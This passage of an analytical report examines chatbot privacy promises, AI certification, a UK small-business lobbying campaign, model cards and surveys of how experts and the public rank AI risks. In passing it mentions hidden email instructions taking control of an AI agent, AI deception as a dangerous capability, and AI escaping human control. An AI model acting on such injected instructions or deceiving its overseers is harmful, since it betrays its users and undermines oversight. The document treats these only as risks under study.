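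All five companies promise in some form not to sell personal data. Christakis considers these promises genuine. They mean that the company doesn't give conversations to another business for that business's own commercial use. Many people would object to such sharing. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey he cites, only 5 percent of US adults accepted selling or sharing data for purposes such as targeted advertising, while just under 29 percent accepted its use for training.

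But a company can make money from a conversation without selling it. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT which tent to buy. OpenAI can use the conversation to choose an advertisement for tents, show it below the answer and charge the retailer. The retailer sees only how the advertisement performed overall, not the chat. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by default it could also use the user's past chats and stored memories to choose them.

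The promise also doesn't cover what the company does with chats itself:

| Chatbot | Trains on consumer chats by default | Ads in chats | A detail that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | US test on the Free and Go plans | Rating an answer can allow training on that whole conversation, even after opting out |
| Gemini | Yes | No | Opting out also means losing most of the saved chat history |
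| Claude | Yes | No | Allowing training extends storage from 30 days to five years |
| Grok | Yes | None disclosed | Rating an answer can override the opt-out, as with ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek | Policy allows it, default unclear | None disclosed | The policy mentions an opt-out but does not clearly explain how to use it |

All five companies also reserve the right to let people read conversations, for example to investigate abuse or check quality. In the survey of US users described earlier, Zou's respondents would have paid more to avoid human review than to avoid training or sponsored answers. Only Google warns users about human review in the chatbot itself, telling them not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

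Outside contractors may have access to users' data, as may companies that store it or provide customer support. Their contracts normally forbid them to use the data for their own purposes, and some sharing, such as for a safety audit, protects users. Christakis complains that users can't find out which of these companies can read their chats. Gemini and Grok can also pass information to other services owned by the same corporate group. For instance, when Gemini sends a location to Google Maps, Google's general privacy policy then applies to that location.

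Deletion promises have gaps too. Deleting a conversation with Claude overrides the five-year storage period, but deleting one with Gemini does not remove a copy that a reviewer has already seen, which Google can keep for up to three years.

A company can also change a promise, so someone who chooses a chatbot for its privacy policy has to keep checking that policy. Anthropic's earlier policy was not to train on consumer chats normally, and according to Christakis this was a significant selling point for people who cared about privacy. The company reversed it in 2025. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements presented Claude as free of ads, but in its blog post on the subject the company left room to "revisit this approach" and promised to explain any change. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called advertising a "last resort" less than two years before his company began testing it.

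### What users want to know

For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people and asked most of them to sketch how an AI product should present security and privacy information. The recruitment notice did not mention either topic, so the study was less likely to attract only people who already cared about them.

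Fourteen of the 21 people chose a tool mainly because it was popular. Ten of those 14 took popularity as a sign of better protection, much as small firms do with big brands. One reasoned that if he had a problem with ChatGPT, everybody else would too. Only seven people mentioned security or privacy unprompted as a reason for choosing or avoiding a tool.

Fifteen people had consulted official documents, but 13 of them had only skimmed. Eight doubted what companies said. One man had looked through the privacy settings in ChatGPT and Copilot and had little faith that they worked as described. A woman, by contrast, felt better after reading part of a privacy policy, though she didn't fully understand it and soon got bored. Like the badge in the earlier market example, the policy reassured her because it existed, whatever its terms were.

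When asked what they wanted to know, people most often mentioned who could access their data (nine people). A promise not to sell data answers only part of that question. Five wanted to know what a company stores, trains on or infers about them, and four wanted independent evaluations. One of the four compared the idea to organic food and wanted certification by both the government and a reputable private body.

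These counts come from only 21 people, so they can't show how common each wish is. But they suggest that vendors would gain little from publishing more text in their own name, because people who doubt a privacy policy will probably doubt a longer one.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A certificate seems to meet the demand for an independent judgement, but buyers need to know what the certifier examined. ISO/IEC 42001, one of the standards that firms told UK regulators they used, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses.

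To get a certificate, a company that sells a customer-service chatbot has to assess the risks of its AI, including the effects on people outside the company, decide how to deal with those risks, give staff clear responsibilities, and check regularly that the arrangements work. An auditor from a certification body then reads the documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that the company follows its own procedures. If those procedures require testing each new version before release, the auditor will want to see records of the tests.

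The auditor does not test how often the chatbot gives wrong answers, and the standard sets no maximum error rate. A company could decide that 5 percent wrong answers is acceptable, document its reasons, monitor the rate and pass. Two certified companies can therefore sell products of very different quality. The certificate also covers only the activities listed in its scope, which may leave out the product a customer is buying.

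Such a certificate still has some value. A company that regularly checks whether its tests match how the product is used is less likely to repeat Workado's mistake. Outside auditors also make it harder for a company to claim procedures it doesn't follow. But the certificate is evidence about how a company manages risk, and a buyer who wants to know how often the chatbot is wrong still needs test results.

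Business buyers may struggle to judge vendors' claims. *Understanding how we describe trustworthy, responsible and ethical AI* describes a study for the UK government that surveyed over 1,000 business leaders and interviewed 30. It looked at the language of AI assurance, the testing, auditing and certification meant to show whether an AI system does what its supplier claims. Houghton, who led the research, concludes that the field has no clear language that people "believe, understand and trust". Businesses pointed to unclear terms and a lack of UK and international standards, and public bodies reported similar problems.

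The study's best-known figure is unclear. Houghton first writes that 44 percent of businesses using AI were confident they could demonstrate compliance with regulations, but later that 44 percent were not confident they were meeting the requirements. Either way, roughly half lacked confidence.

These results suggest general confusion more than one common misreading, but some misreadings are easy to predict. Houghton defines assurance as checking that something works as its makers designed and intended. A buyer who knows that definition and sees an "AI assurance" certificate based on ISO/IEC 42001 could reasonably conclude that somebody has checked the product. One of Fischer and colleagues' interviewees misread "robustness" on a label in much the same way.

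### Why vendors advertise familiar protections

Vendors have a commercial reason to concentrate on privacy and accuracy. A claim brings in money only if buyers worry about the problem and recognise the claim as an answer to it. With *N* potential customers, a share *w* who worry, a share *r* of those who recognise and believe the claim, an extra profit *m* from each of them and a cost *c* of making the claim good, the vendor gains:

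*N* × *w* × *r* × *m* − *c*

Take a vendor with 10,000 potential customers, each worth an extra $10 if the claim persuades them. Suppose 60 percent worry about privacy and half of those believe a promise not to sell data. The promise brings in $30,000. The vendor could also pay experts to test whether hidden instructions in an email can take control of its AI agent. If 10 percent of customers worry about this and a fifth of them understand the test, the claim brings in $2,000. At a cost of $20,000 each, the privacy promise pays for itself and the test loses $18,000, even if the test would prevent more harm. (These figures are invented, and a vendor might still run the test to avoid an expensive incident.)

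This helps explain why advertising tends to confirm what buyers already believe. People hear repeatedly that AI companies might sell their data or that chatbots invent citations, and seldom hear about other failures, so they ask the next vendor about the ones they know. A vendor that taught customers about a new risk would pay for teaching them while its competitors shared the benefit, and it might frighten some customers away from AI altogether.

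The doubts that Cao and colleagues heard complicate this account. If few buyers read or believe privacy claims, *r* is low even for a familiar worry, and a vendor may gain more by spending its money on becoming popular.

### When a claim binds the seller

Vendors can use the formula whether or not their claims are true. Workado did little to support its claim, relying on somebody else's test. The law can make even self-serving advertisements somewhat useful to buyers by penalizing false claims. Once a company has published a specific figure, a regulator can demand the evidence for it.

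The FTC gave final approval to its order against Workado in August 2025. The company may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. It must also email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The version published for comment was to last 20 years and required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. Such a description would have shown buyers that the 98.3 percent figure came from research abstracts.

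The order also protects honest competitors. An FTC official argued that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach consumers. Akerlof made a similar point about used cars.

However, the deterrent is weaker than it looks. The provisions the FTC described include no fine or refund, and Workado faces penalties of up to $53,088 per violation only if it breaks the final order. In the earlier example, a false claim that brought in $30,000 would still be profitable if the vendor had a 5 percent chance of losing $200,000, because the expected loss would be $10,000. It would stop being profitable once the chance rose above 15 percent. Workado also settled the case, so no court ruled on the allegations.

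Regulators can also challenge measurable claims more easily than vague ones. Workado had called its detector "one of the most trusted" as well as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC's single charge concerned the accuracy figure, which it could compare with test results. A cautious vendor might respond by publishing better tests, or by replacing the numbers with words like "trusted" or "responsible", which give buyers less information and regulators less to check.

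A rule against false advertising doesn't give vendors a reason to mention unfamiliar risks either. It can stop a company from falsely claiming that its agent resists hidden instructions, but a company that makes no claim on the subject has much less to fear.

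## How small firms' worries reach the law

A small firm that can't change a supplier's contract can still ask the government to write rules for the supplier. The Federation of Small Businesses (FSB), Britain's largest small-business group, did this in 2026. It based its campaign for new AI rules on a survey of 904 owners it had conducted the previous November.

### What the owners worried about

AI use among the owners had risen from 20 percent in the Federation's 2023 survey to 55 percent, and the share with concerns about AI had risen from 73 to 92 percent. Caterer Licensee's *Trust Gap Threatens £42bn AI Opportunity, FSB says* reports that inaccurate answers were the most common worry, at 54 percent. Paul Wilson, the Federation's policy director, told MPs that firms using AI doubted its accuracy more than firms not using it did, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's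 *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). So this worry probably comes at least partly from experience, as it does among chatbot users.

The rise from 73 to 92 percent is hard to interpret because the two published lists of worries differ. *Redefining Intelligence*, the Federation's earlier report (Russell and Quist, 2024), contains the 2023 results. Its list includes a lack of skills (46 percent), security (31 percent), large companies' greater resources (29 percent) and deepfakes (24 percent), but not inaccurate answers. If the 2023 questionnaire didn't offer that option, adding it later would have raised the share of owners with at least one concern even if nobody had become more worried.

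Abuse of intellectual property is on both lists, and it rose from 20 to 39 percent. Some of that rise could come simply from the spread of AI, because 35 percent of AI users already had this worry in 2023. The 2023 figures imply a much lower share among non-users:

(20 − 0.2 × 35) / 0.8 = 16.25 percent

If users and non-users had each stayed as worried as before, the growth in use alone would have raised the overall share to:

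0.55 × 35 + 0.45 × 16.25 ≈ 27 percent

This accounts for about 7 of the 19 points. The rest suggests that owners did become more worried about their intellectual property, unless the wording of the question changed.

The 55 percent figure may be too high for British businesses in general, since the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade found that only 32 percent were using AI a few months later.

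### From worries to rules

In June 2026, the Federation asked the government for five things: mandatory "model cards" from AI providers, rules on who is liable for AI's mistakes, stronger protection for data and intellectual property, practical support with certification, and tax incentives. The tax incentives concern cost. The Federation did not pair the other four with particular worries, but most of the links are fairly clear:

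| Worry | Share of owners | Closest request |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers | 54% | Liability rules |
| Security | 39% | Support and certification |
| Abuse of intellectual property | 39% | Data and copyright protection |
| Lack of transparency about how models are trained | 38% | Model cards |
| Exposure to legal liability | 30% | Liability rules |
| Uncertainty about using AI legally, ethically and responsibly | 27% | Support and certification |

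The requests address the most common worry, that AI tools will be wrong, least directly. None would limit how often a tool can be wrong or make its supplier publish an error rate. A liability rule determines who pays after a mistake, but it also gives whoever pays a reason to prevent the next one.

The case for making suppliers pay is strongest when they can prevent the harm more cheaply than their customers can. Suppose a fault in a bookkeeping tool affects 1,000 small firms. Each firm could catch it with £200 of checking, or £200,000 in total, while the supplier could fix it once for £20,000. The supplier may not bother if the firms bear the losses, but making it cover them gives it a good reason to spend the £20,000.

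The argument is much weaker when the mistake comes from information only the customer has, such as an out-of-date price list. Suppliers would also raise their prices to cover the claims, so small firms would pay for part of their own protection.

The worry about intellectual property covers at least two problems. An illustrator may find that an AI company has trained a model on her drawings, and tougher copyright enforcement could help her. Wilson described a fashion business that held back from using AI to design T-shirts because it didn't know who would own the designs. Enforcement against AI companies would not settle whether they belonged to the business, the client who wrote the prompt or the AI provider.

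The proposed certification scheme, Responsible AI Essentials, would mainly assess the firm using AI rather than the AI product. Wilson compared it to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic computer security, and hoped it would help firms set limits on their use of AI and perhaps get insurance. It might lead a firm to stop staff pasting client records into free chatbots, but it would not make the chatbots more accurate.

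Few firms may take up the certificate. In its blog post *AI Essentials* (2026), CyberSmart, which has a commercial interest in certification, cites the Federation's own finding that only 3 percent of small businesses held Cyber Essentials in 2025, partly because of the cost and time. CyberSmart also warns that a badly designed certificate could shut small firms out of supply chains if larger customers demanded it.

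### A model card without test scores

On the Federation's model card, AI providers would have to disclose where they store a business's data, whether they train models on it, who owns what the system produces, and who is responsible if something goes wrong (Clark, 2026, *Trust gap threatens small business AI opportunities, FSB warns*). Some providers already publish this information, but not in a consistent or easily accessible form. The Federation wants the cards in one central place, so that thousands of small firms don't each have to investigate the same few suppliers.

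Researchers use the term "model card" for a different document. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short account of what a model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it performed, with separate results for different groups of people where relevant. AuditBoard, a software company, similarly says model cards document how developers created and evaluated a model, its intended uses and its known blind spots.

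A café owner might want a chatbot to answer customers' questions about allergens. The Federation's card would show whether the provider keeps those questions and who is responsible if a customer falls ill. A researcher's card might show that nobody has tested the model on allergens. She needs both cards, but only the researcher's addresses the worry at the top of the Federation's list.

The Federation's card is more like a one-page summary of a contract than a description of a model, so it would work better if each product had its own card. Free and business accounts for the same model can have different privacy terms, and a single card would mislead the customers of one or the other.

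A mandatory card could still help a lot. Most small firms don't read the full terms, but four answers in a standard order would let an owner compare suppliers in minutes. The card would also commit suppliers to specific statements, and a regulator could treat a false statement much as the US Federal Trade Commission treated Workado's accuracy figure.

Two years earlier, the Federation had asked for something closer to the researchers' version. Russell and Quist recommended that providers of the largest models give documentation to developers who build on them. The European Union now requires this, and Heaton (2026) points out in *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* that a British firm building a product on someone else's model can use the requirement. But a firm that only subscribes to a chatbot isn't building on the model in this sense. The 2026 proposal would give ordinary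 customers a right to some information, though less than developers get.

### Where the £42 billion comes from

The Federation said that wider use of AI among small firms could add more than £42 billion a year to the UK economy, and that worries about data, liability and copyright were holding many firms back. National Technology News' *FSB says AI fears preventing small businesses from adding £42bn* explains the calculation. It starts with the average 3 percent rise in revenue that firms reported after adopting AI. It then assumes that half of the 45 percent of firms not using AI adopt it, and that the 55 percent already using it increase their use by half. Small and medium-sized firms have a combined turnover of about £2.8 trillion, so the gain is:

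£2.8 trillion × 0.03 × (0.225 + 0.275) = £42 billion

The arithmetic is correct, but the result holds only if AI caused the whole 3 percent. CyberSmart notes that these are self-reported associations, and that 68 percent of recent adopters had seen no change in revenue. About 24 percent of AI users reported higher revenue. If the other users saw no change on average, revenue at those firms must have grown by an average of 12.5 percent (3 / 0.24) to produce the overall 3 percent. Firms growing that fast probably have advantages besides AI.

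Growth may also lead firms to adopt AI, rather than the other way round. In the 2023 survey, 60 percent of firms that planned to grow by more than a fifth within a year had plans to use AI, compared with 35 percent of all firms.

The estimate also assumes that firms that have so far chosen not to use AI would see the same gain, and that using AI 50 percent more would bring in 50 percent more revenue from it. The second assumption has some support. Firms that used AI for basic tasks reported an average revenue gain of 3 percent, and those that used it for more advanced work, such as developing products, reported 5 percent. But the firms that reported gains were also more likely to have trained their staff and made a plan, so a firm that just uses its chatbot more often may not do as well.

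A separate problem is that turnover is not the same as economic output. A shop that buys a coat for £70 and sells it for £100 adds £100 to its turnover but only £30 to the economy. If the customer would otherwise have bought a similar coat next door, the economy may gain nothing. Suppose AI caused half of the reported rise, and a third of the extra turnover was new output. The estimate would then fall to:

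£42 billion × 1/2 × 1/3 = £7 billion

I made up both fractions, and the true figure could be higher or lower. But they show how far the total can fall under assumptions at least as plausible as the Federation's.

Even a correct estimate would measure the benefit of more AI use, not the benefit of the rules. In the government's research, non-users most often saw no business case for AI, and a model card would not change that. Caterer Licensee's *Burnham Government’s AI Reset Must Build Trust in AI Among Small Firms* reports that in the Federation's own survey, 34 percent of owners said better guidance on implementing technology would encourage them to adopt it, and 31 percent said the same of support to use AI legally, ethically and responsibly. These answers are clearer support for training and advice than for new duties on AI companies.

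Dave Sellick, an accountant with around 50 small and medium-sized clients, gave MPs a gloomier view than Wilson at the same hearing. He used AI heavily himself but had not yet seen a measurable return among his clients. He thought they would benefit more from moving their accounts online first, and that promoting AI to them before then was premature.

### What Parliament and the government did

Wilson presented the Federation's case to the Commons business committee on 16 June 2026. He asked for "upstream" regulation, meaning regulation of the large AI models, and argued that this was easier because there were few big providers. He also wanted the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to become a statutory body responsible for AI.

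The government changed the following month, and the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. Days later, the Federation published its full report, *The Confidence Code*, in which it asked Narayan for certification, vouchers to help firms adopt AI, clearer guidance and training, and standardised model cards. It no longer listed liability rules and copyright enforcement separately, although it still wanted "clear answers" on both. The new requests focused more on help for small firms, which a minister can usually deliver without opposition from AI companies.

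The strongest support for the Federation's position on liability came from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers with a different concern. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, dealt with harms such as sexualised deepfakes, face scanning in public and biased profiling of prisoners. The committee concluded that powerful developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations would give developers as well as deployers a duty to look for risks in advance.

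Small firms might dislike parts of such a bill, because the committee also wants strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights through their use of AI. A recruitment agency with five staff could have a better claim against the company that sold it a biased hiring tool, but also face a penalty for using it.

Ministers had made no firm commitment by late September. *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the government had said since 2024 that it intended to legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill. In a letter to the business committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

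The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including inadequate liability and redress and a lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. It also proposes a legal duty for developers to prevent harm. But most of the gaps, such as the lack of any power to halt a model's release, concern the most advanced models. None concerns copyright or what a supplier does with a customer's data, although the committee separately suggests a framework of digital rights.

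By that point, two parliamentary committees had backed liability reform, but mandatory model cards and new liability rules were still only proposals. Certification had lost ground in February 2026, before the campaign began, when the government decided not to publish its proposed version of AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment tool for organisations using AI. Respondents to a consultation had supported the aim but wanted simpler language and more practical guidance. The government chose to concentrate on basic support for smaller firms, which fits the Federation's requests for guidance and training better than its request for a certificate.

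### Lighter rules in the name of small firms

Politicians and lobbyists have used small firms' difficulties to argue for lighter rules. The European Union's AI Act has included concessions for small firms since its adoption in 2024, such as simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. A large company that breaks the Act's transparency rules, for instance by failing to label a deepfake, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is larger. For a small or medium-sized company, the limit is whichever is smaller, so a company with a turnover of €2 million faces a maximum fine of €60,000 instead of €15 million.

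In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending these concessions from small firms to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees. In the same package, it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, for companies of every size.

The rules for companies that build general-purpose models developed differently. The Commission began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, and later that month it asked several of these companies for information about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. This is close to the upstream regulation that Wilson asked for in Britain. The EU can combine it with concessions for small firms because the two policies mostly apply to different companies.

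In the United States, business groups object mainly to the number of state laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business*, published on 2 October 2026, reports that 66 percent of American small businesses use AI, up from 23 percent in 2023. Six in ten worry that a "patchwork" of state privacy and AI laws will increase their litigation and compliance costs. The Chamber has long argued for a single national standard that would override state laws.

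The campaign against state laws has had mixed results. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, but a presidential order cannot repeal a state's law. Ten months later, the Chamber was still warning of a patchwork of state laws.

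The Chamber's survey is weak evidence for lighter rules. If a firm sells in five states and pays $1,000 to check that it complies with each state's law, one national law would cut its cost from $5,000 to $1,000, even if that law was as strict as the toughest of the five. Concern about a patchwork of state laws therefore supports uniform rules, which could include mandatory model cards. It supports weaker rules only if the national law overrides the state laws and puts little in their place.

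The Chamber's claims about growth share a weakness with the £42 billion figure. It says AI use "is leading to small business job growth". Its evidence is that 47 percent of small businesses say AI is creating jobs, and that firms with AI more often report growing sales, profits and workforces. But firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy AI.

### Who speaks for small firms

The British and American groups have a similar worry, that a small firm could face a legal bill it didn't foresee and can't afford. Britain has no dedicated AI law, and the Federation wants a law that defines who is liable. In the US, where every state can write its own laws, the Chamber wants fewer separate ones. Either change would give owners more certainty, so similar worries can lead to calls for more regulation or less.

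Each group's requests also depend on who its members are. The Chamber represents small companies and large ones, including technology companies, and the large ones benefit when a state drops a law that small firms found confusing. The Federation represents small businesses and the self-employed, who mostly buy AI rather than build it. Its main requests would put duties on suppliers, while it campaigns to reduce the duties on its own members. *Playing by the rules*, its report on regulation, argues that easing the burden would return "millions of hours and billions of pounds" to small firms. These positions are consistent, but the Federation is asking for safety that somebody else would pay for, at least at first.

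Small firms that build AI have different interests, so a minister who wants to help small business can face conflicting requests. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, appeared alongside Wilson at the June hearing. She listed copyright among the "regulatory hindrances" that might make it hard for Britain to build its own large language model. Wilson's organisation was asking for tougher copyright enforcement against AI companies.

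The conflict can arise within a single sale. If a bakery buys a booking assistant from a software company with ten employees, exempting that company from documenting its product saves it money but leaves the bakery without the information it needs to judge the assistant. Regulating only the largest models, as Wilson suggested, avoids some of this conflict because the duties would fall on a few companies that can afford them. Such rules would help the bakery if the underlying model was at fault, but not if the mistake was in the software the small company built around it.

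## Where these beliefs differ from researchers' priorities

Chatbot users and small firms mostly ask for protection from problems they have already encountered or can easily imagine. Specialists in AI risk give more weight to harms that have not happened yet, but many other AI researchers do not.

### What risk specialists rank highest

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds that lets participants learn from one another without deferring to the most famous. The specialists first rated the risks and gave their reasons in September 2025. In October and November they saw how the others had answered and read their anonymous reasons, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

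For each risk they knew about, the specialists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. These five risks had the highest average severity if companies and governments add no new safeguards:

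| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm if a criminal used them, if there were an accident, or if an AI system had the wrong goals. Competitive dynamics are races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems.

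The order of the five means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The chance of catastrophe is more informative than the average score, because risks with the same average can have very different worst outcomes. A risk certain to cause severe harm would score 4, and so would a risk with a 50% chance of catastrophe (5) and a 50% chance of "substantial" harm (3), meaning 1 to 99 casualties.

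The specialists put that chance at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. When they assumed pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment.

These figures are alarming, but "catastrophic" covers very different events, since either a million deaths or a $100 billion financial loss would qualify. US policymakers value a life at $10 million, which would put a million deaths at $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. A specialist who gave false information a 13 percent chance of causing a catastrophe may have expected financial losses but no deaths.

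The specialists may also have been more worried than their colleagues, since they volunteered for a study of AI risk and rated only the risks they worked on. Earlier research found that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but these were for far worse events, such as the death of 800 million people.

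For nearly every risk, the specialists judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable. They gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and at most a moderate share to users. The same is true in other dangerous industries, such as aviation, where passengers suffer most from a crash but engineers and regulators have to prevent it.

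Practitioners do not always agree with researchers. Almost all the programmers Klemmer and colleagues interviewed held the person using the AI responsible for flaws in the code it generates. More evidence would not settle this disagreement, because it is largely about who should act.

### What other AI researchers worry about

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed a much broader group. In June and July 2024, the team at University College London invited authors of recent AI papers to take part and received 4,260 usable responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it in their own words. The team sorted the answers into about 50 categories, with up to three for each answer. These are some of them:

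| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Performance, including invented answers | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O’Donovan and colleagues see the last figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. But several other categories contain related worries: alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). If no answer fell into two of these categories, the total would be:

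3.4 + 4.0 + 2.0 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 12 percent

Worries about how people use AI should be counted the same way. Nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so these worries are still about twice as common.

Respondents could also name only one main worry, and even the most common category accounted for only about one answer in ten. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction might still name deepfakes, because she sees them every week. Extinction was the main worry for 3.4 percent, but many others may also take it seriously.

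Much of the conflict with the Delphi study probably comes from who took part. Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on AI risk, while O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to anyone who had published an AI paper. Fewer than 8 percent of those contacted started the O'Donovan survey. Its respondents also answered more than a year earlier, when AI was much less capable, and some may have changed their minds since.

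Researchers also disagree about what AI will become. About half (51 percent) thought that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was inevitable. Of these, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of the rest. The rest were more likely to worry about hype (10 percent, compared with 2 percent).

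Deliberate harm was the top concern in both studies. When Saeri and colleagues asked every specialist to pick three risks from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8 percent. Malicious use was the most common worry among the AI researchers.

### A tool or something like a mind

People who work with AI also rely on analogies to understand it. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 44 AI professionals, including managers, data scientists and researchers. They held 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and spoke to 13 people both times.

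The professionals disagreed about whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker. One called the idea of an AI coworker "a marketing ploy". Another would not call a chatbot an entity, only "an early proto-entity". A manager said of her conversation with a chatbot, "I love it, but it scares me at the same time."

Each picture suggests a different source of danger. If AI is only a tool, the danger comes from whoever uses it. One interviewee had sat on an AI ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on any standards. He blamed colleagues who wanted to treat AI as a moral agent. He thought the person who gave the order was the guilty one.

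Someone who sees AI as a kind of mind may fear the system itself, but may also see it as a safeguard. The man who spoke of a proto-entity thought obedient tools would let evil people do enormous damage, and wanted an AI intelligent enough to refuse. A company that shared the first man's view might focus on vetting its customers, while one that shared the second's might train its model to refuse dangerous requests.

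A researcher at a leading AI laboratory instead pictured a model as containing a "cacophony" of millions of personalities, probably with no overarching goal. Someone who thinks this way may find it far-fetched that an AI would quietly follow its own plan, although a criminal could still misuse the model.

The interviewees came from LinkedIn events about AI, and few of them specialized in risk, so the study cannot show how common each view is among researchers. But it does show that people with technical knowledge still rely on folk theories. These professionals inferred what could go wrong from their idea of what AI is, much as Wash's computer users did with viruses.

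### What developers write down

Developers can use a model card to tell potential users about a model's risks. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined all 461,181 cards that were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, in July 2024.

Only 14 percent had a section on risk, and about 85 percent of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. That leaves 9,668 cards, or about 2 percent of the total, and many of these had copied their text from other cards. Rao and colleagues compared the 37,401 mentions of risk in them with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the collection that Gao and colleagues also used:

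| Type of risk | Developers' mentions | Recorded harms |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

"System safety" here mostly refers to models not working well enough, rather than to loss of control. AI pursuing its own goals accounted for less than 1 percent of both the mentions and the recorded harms.

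The two categories developers mentioned most make up about half of the recorded harms, so their concerns are relevant. They wrote far less about malicious use, which includes the fraud, scams and manipulation behind 15 percent of incidents. Developers can see a model's errors when they test it, but they have to imagine how other people might misuse it. These developers wrote mainly about the model's own performance, much as the IBM developers ranked risks by whether they could make the product fail.

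Rao and colleagues also examined a repository of 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks. Malicious use made up 17 percent of its entries, and they conclude that researchers overlook this risk too. That conclusion is less convincing, because the gap between 17 and 22 percent is small and a framework that aims to be complete may list a minor risk and a grave one once each. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers directly, malicious use came first.

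Social, economic and environmental harms make up 18 percent of the repository's entries but only 4 percent of incidents in the AI Incident Database. This gap isn't good evidence that researchers exaggerate these harms, because the database relies on news reports, which favor harms with a clear victim, date and culprit, such as a deepfake that tricks a family out of its savings. No newspaper will report that a graduate never got an interview because AI now does the junior work, and the graduate may not know the reason either. Rao and colleagues make a similar point about slow harms, and regard researchers' attention to them as forward-looking.

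A count of incidents also ignores how serious each one was. In the database, an image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll counts the same as a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers.

The news is an even worse guide to rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, or nearly 10 percent over five years. The chance that it does not happen in ten years is:

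0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

The incident record is useful for assessing harms that are frequent and easy to see, such as fraud. But it provides very little evidence about whether people will lose control of AI, since ten years of news would probably contain no trace of that risk.

### Experts and the public on the same questions

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Both groups rated scenarios from the same set of 71 about AI in the next ten years, which makes their views easier to compare. Each person rated 15 scenarios for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to 100.

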